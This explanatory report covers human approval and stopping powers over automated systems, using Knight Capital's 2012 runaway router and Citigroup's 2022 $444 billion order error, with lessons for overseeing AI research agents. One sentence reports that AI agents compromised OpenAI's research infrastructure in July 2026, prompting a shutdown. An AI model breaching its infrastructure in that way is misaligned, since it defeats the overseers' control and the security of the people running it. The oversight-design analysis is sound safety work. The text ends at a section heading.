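# Human authority over high-stakes actions in automated trading, software operations and industrial control, and its lessons for AI research

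## How authority is divided between machines and people

Many industries let machines carry out routine actions on their own and reserve large, risky or irreversible ones for people. Trading software routinely sends orders without human approval, but an unusually large order may need a risk officer's agreement. Deployment software installs new versions of a program on a company's servers, but at some companies a committee must approve the change first. In a chemical plant, automatic controllers open and close valves, while an operator decides when to restart after a shutdown. Companies usually manage this division by sorting actions into stakes tiers, which are classes ranked by how much harm an error could do. Each tier has its own rule on who or what may authorise an action. The rules take effect at gates, which are points in a process that an action cannot pass until an automatic or human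 check has cleared it.

AI research now divides work between machines and people in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's AI agents (systems that write and run code over many steps) were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, while people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote, changed and ran the training code for more than 220 experiments. Nobody can look closely at every experiment at that pace, so someone has to choose which ones a person must see.

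### What makes an action high-stakes

Judging an action only by the size of the possible loss is misleading, because it ignores whether the loss can be reversed. A company that pays $50 million into the wrong account may have the money back by the next morning, while one that deletes the only copy of a modest database has lost it for good. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for deciding how far AI may build, defend and attack-test software unsupervised, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Its other criteria include the severity of the harm, the time available for the decision, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can tamper with the inputs.

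It can be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the software tools that AI agents use into five reversibility classes. When one of its coauthors, Shaad Sufi, reviewed 150 of those tools, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings (50.7%) matched the draft classes; 67 were higher on the scale and six were lower. Some of the differences arose from questions about who can carry out the recovery and whether anyone outside has already seen the result. For example, a company can delete an email from its server, but the recipient may already have read it. Sufi mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, so the figure is weak evidence of how often two people working independently would agree.

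The speed at which an error spreads also matters, because staff have no time to notice one that reaches every machine within a minute. Engineers therefore use canary releases, in which they give a change to a small share of users or machines first to see whether it does harm.

Many small actions can also have a large combined effect. A single order for $5,000 would not worry a risk officer, but 10,000 of them come to $50 million. A single fault in a program that placed them all could make every order wrong, whereas 10,000 people placing them independently would make only a few mistakes.

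Turning these measures into tiers still takes judgement. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common scheme based on reversibility and impact, in which software refuses actions on a deny list, allows those on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. Reviewers can disagree about what belongs on each list. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three simulated reviewers, each a language model playing a different temperament, labelled the same 125 actions of a coding agent. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. The gap came mostly from differences in appetite for risk, so more information about the actions would not remove it, though real people might split differently.

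### Four powers a person may hold

"Human oversight" can mean at least four different powers:

- **to approve beforehand**, so that an action waits until a person agrees to it;
- **to stop** something that is already running;
- **to override a limit**, letting through an action that a control has blocked;
- **to restart** a system after a stop.

A person can have one of these kinds of authority without the others. A train passenger can pull the emergency brake but has no say in whether the train leaves the station and cannot restart it after it stops.

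Much of the argument about oversight confuses approving an action with stopping one. Ghanem distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each action, from a person "on the loop", who sets bounds in advance, watches, and can veto or halt. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the same two terms and add a person "in command", who keeps final authority over the whole system. They assign a person on the loop to low-risk systems and a person in the loop to riskier ones. This works as long as there is time to ask for approval. When a dangerous action cannot wait, Ghanem limits the choice to letting the machine act within strict bounds or not automating the action at all.

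If a trader who wants to place an order can also override the limit on it, the limit serves only as a reminder. Ghanem therefore makes a named owner, independent of the team that builds or runs the system, responsible for any decision to change the limits or disable a control.

Restarting a system brings back the hazard that stopping it often reduces, so someone has to judge whether the cause of the stop has gone. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI agents inside companies, lists restarting a safety-critical industrial process among the actions that may need human approval, alongside permanently blocking a bank account. A restart can also be partial. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training and then restored it with significant new restrictions.

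### The basic controls

Six terms recur in every industry covered here.

| Control | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Stops an action, and the person or system proposing it cannot override it | A microwave oven will not run with its door open |
| Soft block | Stops an action until the person proposing it chooses to go on | An email program asks whether to send a message with no subject line |
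| Preventive control | Acts before the action takes effect | A pharmacist checks a prescription before handing over the medicine |
| Detective control | Notices a problem after the action has taken effect | A customer spots a strange payment on a bank statement |
| Kill switch | Stops an automated system at once, by a person's hand or on a preset condition | A treadmill halts when the runner's safety cord pulls loose |
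| Aggregate limit | Caps the combined effect of many actions | A lift will not move when its passengers together weigh too much |

The categories overlap. Hard and soft blocks are both preventive controls, and an aggregate limit can be either hard or soft. Whether a block is hard or soft depends on who is trying to override it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory branch, defines a hard block in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading arm as one that an individual trader cannot override, which leaves open whether someone more senior can. The notice also gives an example of a missing aggregate limit. One desk's order system had a hard block at $2 billion for each stock in a basket, but none for the basket's total value.

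Official guidance generally puts preventive controls first. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, emphasises them in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), its guidance for federal managers. A detective control finds an error only after it has happened, which leaves someone with a loss to repair. That works well for a mistaken payment that the bank can reverse, but badly for a deleted archive that cannot be restored.

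### When human review pays

A simple rule helps illustrate what a person's approval is worth, though no industry described here sets its limits this way.

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *q* the chance that a reviewer notices the error, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, the reviewer catches a share *q* of the errors, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, and the company pays *c* every time. Review therefore pays when

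*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a machine is wrong twice in a thousand actions (*p* = 0.002), a reviewer catches four errors in five (*q* = 0.8), and a review costs $100. If an error would cost *L*, each review prevents an average loss of 0.0016 × *L*, so it is worth its cost when *L* is above $100 / 0.0016, or $62,500. The review saves an average of $16 when an error would cost $10,000, and $1,600 when it would cost $1 million.

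The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the machine becomes ten times more reliable, review is worth the money only for losses above $625,000. Reversibility also matters, because *L* should count only the loss that remains after any repair. If a company can always recover 90% of what an error costs, the error has to cost ten times as much before review is worthwhile.

Published rules for AI agents tend to be cruder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent asks a person if any one of three conditions holds: its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. A trivial email therefore needs the same confirmation as a ruinous deletion, because it can't be unsent. The rule avoids the need to estimate *L*, which is often the hardest number to get, but it leaves out the burden of asking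 the reviewer and the chance that the reviewer will notice a problem.

### Where the rule fails

The calculation's first weakness is that it treats each action separately. Each of the 10,000 orders of $5,000 is far below the $62,500 threshold, so nobody reviews any of them. Suppose there is a 0.002 chance that the program producing them has a fault that would lose the full value of every order. One review of the program, with the same chance of noticing the fault, would prevent an average loss of $80,000. It therefore makes sense to review the program rather than each order, and to set an aggregate limit in case the reviewer misses the fault.

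Automated systems can also do damage faster than people can stop them. If a faulty system loses $1 million a minute and an engineer needs 20 minutes to notice, find the cause and shut it down, the loss is $20 million even if the engineer makes no mistakes. An automatic stop set at $2 million would limit the loss to about that amount. The trading firm Knight Capital had a similar failure in 2012, when nobody could stop an automated router in time.

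In cases like these, a person has to exercise authority earlier, by setting the limit. Ghanem calls the result an action envelope. An accountable person defines a class of actions that the machine may take at full speed, and people audit them afterwards. All of these actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and the machine may not take any that cannot wait. An independent automatic watchdog may trigger the halt, but someone still has to choose its thresholds and answer for them.

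Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. When a computer is leaking data to an intruder, every minute spent looking for an approver adds to the damage, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a gate with no exceptions can become unsafe for this reason. In terms of the rule, *c* then exceeds the loss that the review was meant to prevent. Designers must also decide what happens if no approver answers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lets each organisation choose whether an unanswered request cancels the action or keeps it on hold.

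The rule's least obvious failure is that it treats *q*, the share of errors a reviewer notices, as fixed. Suppose a company's machines propose 200 actions a day, 20 that could each lose $1 million and 180 that could each lose $10,000, and that one in 500 of each kind is an error. If a reviewer looks only at the 20 large ones and notices four errors in five, the reviews prevent an average loss of $32,000 a day. If the company sends all 200 for review and the reviewer starts skimming and notices only one error in five, the reviews prevent an average loss of $8,720 a day, about a quarter as much, even though there are ten times as many of them.

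The evidence on how far *q* falls in practice is mixed. In a simulation in Turan's paper, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With the best setting, which sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous actions got through. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% got through. Both figures are high because the test set was deliberately hard, and the finding that reviewing every action was worse follows from the assumption that reviewers tire.

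*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, whose records system had shown them more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder dropped by 30%. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The clinicians' total workload made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results fit poorly with a model in which attention simply declines with the number of requests, and better with one in which people stop reading when too many requests arrive together and too few contain new information. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of *q*, though, because clinicians often have good reason to dismiss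 an alert.

If that reading is right, approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up, depends partly on what a company sends for review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 result in which sending reviewers only selected cases raised detection by about 15% compared with sending them every case. That gain was measured at a false-alarm rate of 1% and may not hold at other rates. Reviewers also cannot catch errors in actions they are never sent.

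## Knight Capital, 2012: an automated router that nobody could stop in time

On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router at Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes and nearly bankrupted it. Knight was a New Jersey brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. No one at the firm reviewed the router's orders, nor was anyone expected to. At that volume, people could control the system only by setting limits beforehand and stopping it if it went wrong. Knight had some limits, and senior staff were watching the positions build up that morning, but this did not prevent the loss.

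The most detailed official account of the incident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC set out to establish which rules the firm had broken, which is a narrower aim than explaining why its staff acted as they did.

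### What the market access rule required

The main rule was Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, which applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these firms to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take the firm's total exposure over capital thresholds set in advance. The controls must also be designed to reject orders that look erroneous because their price or size is implausible or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

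The capital threshold is therefore an aggregate limit that acts as a hard block. People set the limit and check that it works, but nobody has to be watching when an order breaches it.

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, the SEC explained why it wanted an automatic control. It gave the example of a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

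One commenter on the draft rule suggested counting only completed trades, so that a system would block further orders once those trades had passed the limit. This would have turned a preventive control into one that detected breaches afterwards. The SEC rejected the idea because exposure could build up too quickly. It required firms to count orders as they were entered, but let them discount orders unlikely to result in a trade. For example, a firm whose orders led to a trade one time in ten might count each at a tenth of its value.

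Firms had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011 and with the rest, including the capital thresholds, from 30 November 2011, eight months before Knight's failure.

### The old code

Knight's router, called SMARS, took in large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. A parent order for 10,000 shares might become 100 child orders for 100 shares each. A router like this has to count the shares it has already bought or sold so that it stops when the parent order is filled.

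SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which had such a counter. The SEC found that Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The move broke the function, so if anything activated Power Peg again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an undated retelling based on public sources and second-hand accounts from former insiders, adds that Power Peg's tests began to fail during the 2005 work and that engineers deleted them because nobody used the function.

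The fault did no harm for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange created the Retail Liquidity Program to attract small investors' orders by offering them better prices. The SEC approved it on 3 July 2012 and it opened on 1 August, which left trading firms four weeks to prepare. They were also busy with other changes. By early August, the exchange had changed its trading rules 35 times that year, according to Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012).

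Knight wrote new code for the program and planned to delete Power Peg at the same time. Its engineers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once turned Power Peg on. On servers with the new code, "yes" meant that the order belonged to the Retail Liquidity Program, but on servers with the old code it still turned on Power Peg. The change was therefore safe only if every server received the new code.

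### Seven servers out of eight

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. No second technician checked the installation, and the SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

*The Knight Capital Disaster* describes the mistake differently. In that version there were ten servers, and the technician used a script to update them all. One server was down for maintenance, so the script skipped it but still reported success. The SEC's order is the better authority, but if this version is right, a colleague checking the update would have found the old code only by looking at each server rather than relying on the script's report.

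Knight's staged installation resembled a canary release, but it revealed no problem, probably because orders carrying the flag arrived only on 1 August. Until then, the eighth server had no reason to run Power Peg and would have behaved as it had for years. The staging tested whether the new code harmed ordinary trading, not how the old code would handle flagged orders. This explanation is inferred from the dates in the SEC's order, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* supports it. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that the new software ran for three days without errors before the flagged orders began, and that a limited test with such orders used a server that had the new version.

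Knight had one more chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some orders for the new program arrived before the open, and between about 8:01 a.m. and 9:30 an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open either.

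### What the router did

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for each parent order, however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete, but that information did not reach the router.

The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 executions per customer order, and almost 1,500 per second. In its 2010 example, the SEC was fairly close on the speed of such a failure but underestimated how long people would take to stop it.

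By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. Its own orders had moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Much of the loss appears to have come from selling overpriced shares back into the market, according to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012).

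Most of the trades were also irreversible. The exchange's parent company reviewed 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved by at least 30% from the start of trading, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. Knight had to pay for the rest. It first put the loss at $440 million, the figure in most early reports, then raised it to $461.1 million before tax in its third-quarter results (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

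### Why nobody stopped it

Senior Knight staff saw large positions building up as the market opened. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) quotes the New York Stock Exchange's chief executive as saying that the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes". The first call came at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). The router kept trading for roughly 40 minutes after that.

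One reason is that Knight's staff could see the positions but had little help in interpreting them. Their main risk tool, PMON, displayed positions after trades had taken place. The SEC found several weaknesses in it:

- It did not show the limits for each account, so a viewer had to know them already.
- It raised no automatic alert when a position passed its limit.
- It fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.
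- It had no connection to order entry and could not block anything.

The unwanted trades were also collecting in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that the firm's systems could not match to an open customer order, along with other positions. Staff could see the account growing but could not quickly tell which system was responsible. They went through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to Bloomberg News.

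Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This worsened the problem because those servers went back to the old code, and new orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on them too.

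Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a critique of the SEC's order from a software operations blog, points out that going back to the last working version, as Knight's engineers did, is a normal response when new software misbehaves. But going back is safe only if the old version is safe, and the engineers had not yet found the fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses from growing, whichever version was causing them.

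It is unclear whether Knight had a working kill switch. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that a simple command could normally halt a runaway program at once. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that someone at Knight used a kill switch at 10:15, while the Journal's sources said the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off. If Knight had a switch, its staff lacked a rule for when to use it. Disconnecting a large broker loses business and worries customers, so an engineer might reasonably have hoped to find the bug in the next few minutes. Without a rule, someone had to weigh those consequences against a trading loss that PMON was reporting late and inaccurately.

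Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, although SMARS didn't have one. The SEC noted in a footnote that one of the firm's trading groups had strategies that shut down by themselves when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

### How quickly a linked limit would have acted

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account's gross position, which is the value of shares bought plus the value of shares sold short, but no automatic control enforced it. The SEC's figures can be used to estimate what would have happened if one had.

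The final gross position was $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion. The router took about 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, to build it. If the position grew evenly, it grew by

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.46 million per second,

so it would have reached the $2 million limit after

$2 million / $2.46 million per second ≈ 0.8 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the account started the day empty and received all of the unwanted trades. It also assumes that the control had an up-to-date count and could block the router's orders immediately. A control that took its figures from PMON would have acted later than calculated, because PMON fell behind under heavy trading. One that counted orders as they went out, as the rule required, might have acted earlier.

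The assumption of even growth is certainly wrong. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared trading volume on the exchange with its average over the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above that average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third, and it peaked at 9:58 at about six times the average. The router therefore probably started slowly.

Even so, the limit would probably have taken effect within a minute. Trading was 12% above normal in the first minute and, on a generous reading, 600% above normal at its peak. If Knight caused all of the extra trading, its rate in the first minute was 2% of its peak rate. Its average rate can't have been higher than its peak rate, so its position grew in the first minute at no less than 2% of the average rate. That comes to at least about $49,000 a second, or $3 million over the minute, which is more than the limit. The estimate is rough,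 since the extra 12% could partly be chance.

A $2 million limit might have been too low for a hard block. If harmless trades often took the 33 Account past it, the block would have kept interrupting a router that handled at least 1% of US share trading. The rule required a threshold for the whole firm, which would have been much higher. The table gives some possible thresholds, and the result if a person had disconnected the router at 9:40, five minutes after the exchange's call. It assumes that the position grew at a constant rate and that Knight lost 6.9% of it, as in the actual event.

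| What stops the router | Time after the open | Gross position | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| Limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| Limit of $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $500 million | $35 million |
| Limit of $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $1 billion | $69 million |
| A person, at 9:40 | 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
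| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The estimated losses for the early stops are probably too high, because a smaller position would have moved prices less. The exact threshold matters fairly little, since a limit 500 times higher than the one on the 33 Account would still have prevented about 85% of the loss.

### Which missing control mattered most

The cheapest missing control was a second check of the installation, and the SEC thought such a "simple double-check" could have prevented the event. By the rule for when human review pays, a $100 check that catches four in five errors is worthwhile against a $1 million loss if more than one installation in 8,000 goes wrong. Knight clearly should have had one. But it would have protected the firm only against this kind of mistake, and only if the checker looked at the servers themselves.

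jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post about the order, ranks the missing second check as perhaps the least serious of three failures. It puts the untested change of 2005 first, on the grounds that engineers should test any code they leave in a system, even if nobody uses it. A retest might well have found the broken counter. It would have had the same weakness as the second check, though, since it guards against one fault and the next one may be somewhere else.

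Comparing the router's output with its input would have caught a wider range of faults. If customers have asked for 10,000 shares and the router has bought 20,000, something is wrong, whatever the cause. All 212 customer orders were valid and the error arose inside the router, so only a check on its output could have found it. A post on jrvarma.in questions the SEC's complaint that SMARS lacked controls of its own, because other systems had already checked the orders before they reached the router. It compares a further check to asking for a customer's password again in every part of a program. That analogy would hold only if the SEC had wanted SMARS to repeat the earlier checks.

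An output comparison might have stopped Power Peg even sooner than a position limit, perhaps after the first overfilled order. But it can't detect mistakes in the incoming orders. If another system had sent SMARS a million mistaken parent orders, the router would have executed them as instructed and the totals would have matched.

The firm-wide limit therefore seems the most important omission. It would have worked without anyone knowing about Power Peg, the eighth server or the reused flag. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), based on interviews with more than 30 people in the industry, gives another reason to prefer controls that do not depend on the cause. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (those trading with their own money) and every exchange had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, and the researchers found no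 clear pattern in the causes. Their suggestions for containing a loss like Knight's included a kill switch and caps on position size, on the money a firm could lose and on the number of orders it could send in a given time.

The next control, a shutdown rule, would have prevented most of the loss if staff had followed it promptly, but even a disconnection at 9:40 might have left a loss of tens of millions of dollars. The rule would still have been valuable as a backup, because an automatic limit can fail too.

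Kitchen Soap objects to this way of reasoning. Once the outcome is known, it is easy to list things that would have prevented it, but such a list does not explain why competent people thought their system was safe. The post argues that people judge whether controls were "reasonably designed" by the result, so Knight's controls would have counted as adequate the day before the failure. It also asks whether the SEC would have written about the emails in the same way if there had been one, or 10,000.

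The objection works well for the emails and fairly well for the second technician, because neither looked critical before 1 August. It is much weaker for the firm-wide limit, because the SEC had explained in 2010 why firms needed one, using an example very like the later accident, and the rule had required one for eight months. Knight could also have noticed before the accident that PMON could not block an order.

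A firm might go without such a limit partly because checks before a trade slow it down. Most of the firms that built their own trading systems told the Chicago Fed that they applied fewer checks to some strategies for this reason, and some firms relied on others in the chain to catch errors. Something similar may have happened inside Knight. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, SMARS was built for speed and left most risk checks to the trading servers, whose records of their own positions were inaccurate that morning.

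### Earlier errors and narrow repairs

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011, it used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to generate automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to the checklist for such exercises. These were sensible repairs to that system, but the SEC found that Knight did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. It concluded that Knight had "reacted to the events narrowly" by trying only to prevent the same problem from recurring.

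Narrow repairs can also introduce new faults. One firm that spoke to the Chicago Fed had suffered two runaway algorithms. It added more checks after the first, and the second came from a bug introduced while fixing the code that had caused the first.

The reviews required by the market access rule should have exposed the gap, but Knight's compliance staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, which can't reveal a missing control. PMON displayed positions as intended, but nobody considered whether it could prevent an order, or what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was also incomplete. Knight added the desk responsible for the 2011 loss to it only in July 2012, nearly a year after the deadline.

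The chief executive's certification did not prevent the failure either. In March 2012 he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance, as did the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him. Correct wording would have met the legal requirement, but the limit would still not have been connected to the router. The rule made the chief executive answerable for the controls, but he relied on reviews that had not covered what would happen if the router failed.

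### The penalty and the merger

Knight ran short of capital almost at once. Its shares closed at $10.33 the day before the accident and at $2.58 the day after it. On 6 August a group of investors paid $400 million for preferred stock convertible into about 73% of the company's common shares. Knight acknowledged in a filing, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), that there had been "substantial doubt" about whether the company could continue.

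Knight combined with GETCO, another automated trading firm and one of its rescuers, on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. In the SEC settlement that October, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about 2.6% of what it had lost in the accident, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including the link between firm-wide limits and order entry. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, though the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that two exchanges had already brought their own cases.

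## Citigroup, 2022: a trader who clicked through 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic controls stopped most of it, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in 14 minutes and lost $48 million. The trader had to confirm the order on two separate screens before any of it could go ahead, and did so both times, whereas nobody at Knight Capital had reviewed the router's orders.

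Two UK regulators published their findings, known as final notices, in May 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) covered four years of weak trading controls, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) focused on the day of the incident. Citigroup settled with both and did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to the FCA's press release.

### The wrong field

The trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells products that track the price of shares or indices. A client's trade in index futures that morning had left the bank with about $1 billion of exposure to world share prices. The trader wanted to offset part of this by selling 349 stocks from 13 European countries together, as a basket.

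A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order into the desk's order management system, PTE. The system accepted either the basket's value in dollars or a number of index units. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket was more than 7,600 times too large.

The trader then checked a field that normally displayed the basket's value. To calculate it, PTE multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price, but the data feed for that price was down and the software used a default price of −1. The field therefore read −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on. This check could not reveal the mistake because the figure was only the trader's own entry with a minus sign. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total,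 but the trader did not check them.

### Two pop-ups

At 08:56, PTE displayed a pop-up listing 711 warnings. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the other 646 were soft. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so the whole list filled 40 screens. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through the list.

The most relevant warning was at the bottom. The order had triggered the desk's $100 million soft block on a basket's total value. But PTE could not calculate the total without the missing market data, so the warning showed only that the value could not be found.

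The length of the list was a sign that something had gone wrong. The average order in a $58 million basket of 349 stocks would be about $166,000, far below the $50 million at which a single stock triggered a soft warning. However, the first 18 lines gave little indication that the list had 711.

PTE then displayed a second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation". According to the FCA, it contained a table with the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". That total was correct and about 3,400 times what the trader intended, so it is hard to blame the mistake entirely on the long list.

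The regulators do not explain why the trader missed it. The law firm Linklaters, in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, suggests that the design may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, because one click cleared hundreds of them. An earlier incident supports this. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a PTE pop-up and sent out a basket with price limits that should not have applied to it. The PRA found that the trader had indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, Citigroup's internal auditors also reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders were overriding soft blocks in PTE appropriately. A trader who dismissed a warning without reading it would therefore usually have faced no consequences.

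### Where the $444 billion went

After the second click, the remaining orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system. The FCA's figures trace the basket through each stage.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by CitiSmart on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
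| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

This explains why accounts of the incident give different totals. PTE's hard blocks stopped $248 billion. CitiSmart rejected another $7 billion because of missing data and markets closed for the bank holiday, which brings the total blocked to the $255 billion in the FCA's press release. The same $7 billion is the difference between the $196 billion that left PTE and the $189 billion that reached the trading algorithm. The final figure in the table is $1.4 billion lower than subtraction gives, probably because it leaves out the shares already sold.

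The trader had selected an algorithm that spreads an order over the day, in line with the usual pattern of trading. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had partly filled 283 of the 284 accepted orders but sold only 0.7% of their total value. Its slow pace probably limited the loss as much as the later controls did, although the trader had not chosen the algorithm for safety. A faster one might have sold far more before the suspensions took effect.

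Even so, the sales coincided with a sharp fall in several European markets. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close.

### The people who were watching

The Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored the orders that Citigroup's own traders sent through CitiSmart. It was short of staff, and one post had been vacant for a year. Because of planned leave, it handed this work over at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, to a desk that usually monitored orders from outside clients.

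As the orders arrived, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order, because every order was above $25 million. The monitoring screen clearly showed that all the orders came from one trader. The system could only flag the orders, not block them, and nobody acted on the alerts. The covering desk noticed the market falling, but it called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause while handling clients' questions.

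A separate risk team watched for disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team missed most of the value involved. It emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. When nobody replied, it waited four hours before following up.

The pop-up displayed every warning separately, and the software on this team's screens had the opposite fault. A single alert giving the trader's name, the number of suspended orders and their total value would have been more useful than 234 alerts or eight. After an error in May 2018 that cost it $2.7 million, Citigroup had already concluded that its main monitoring tool should rank alerts by value, and the PRA noted that the tool had also failed to link related orders.

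The trader found the mistake largely by chance. At 09:07, the trader opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected the bank to have a positive exposure of about $1.08 billion, but the screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

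This check worked because the risk system showed the bank's actual position, while the field in PTE showed what the trader had typed. An earlier phone call from the covering desk could have prevented most of the damage. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. If the pace was even, a call that led to a cancellation within two minutes would have left roughly $200 million sold instead of $1.4 billion.

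### Limits that were missing, too high or out of date

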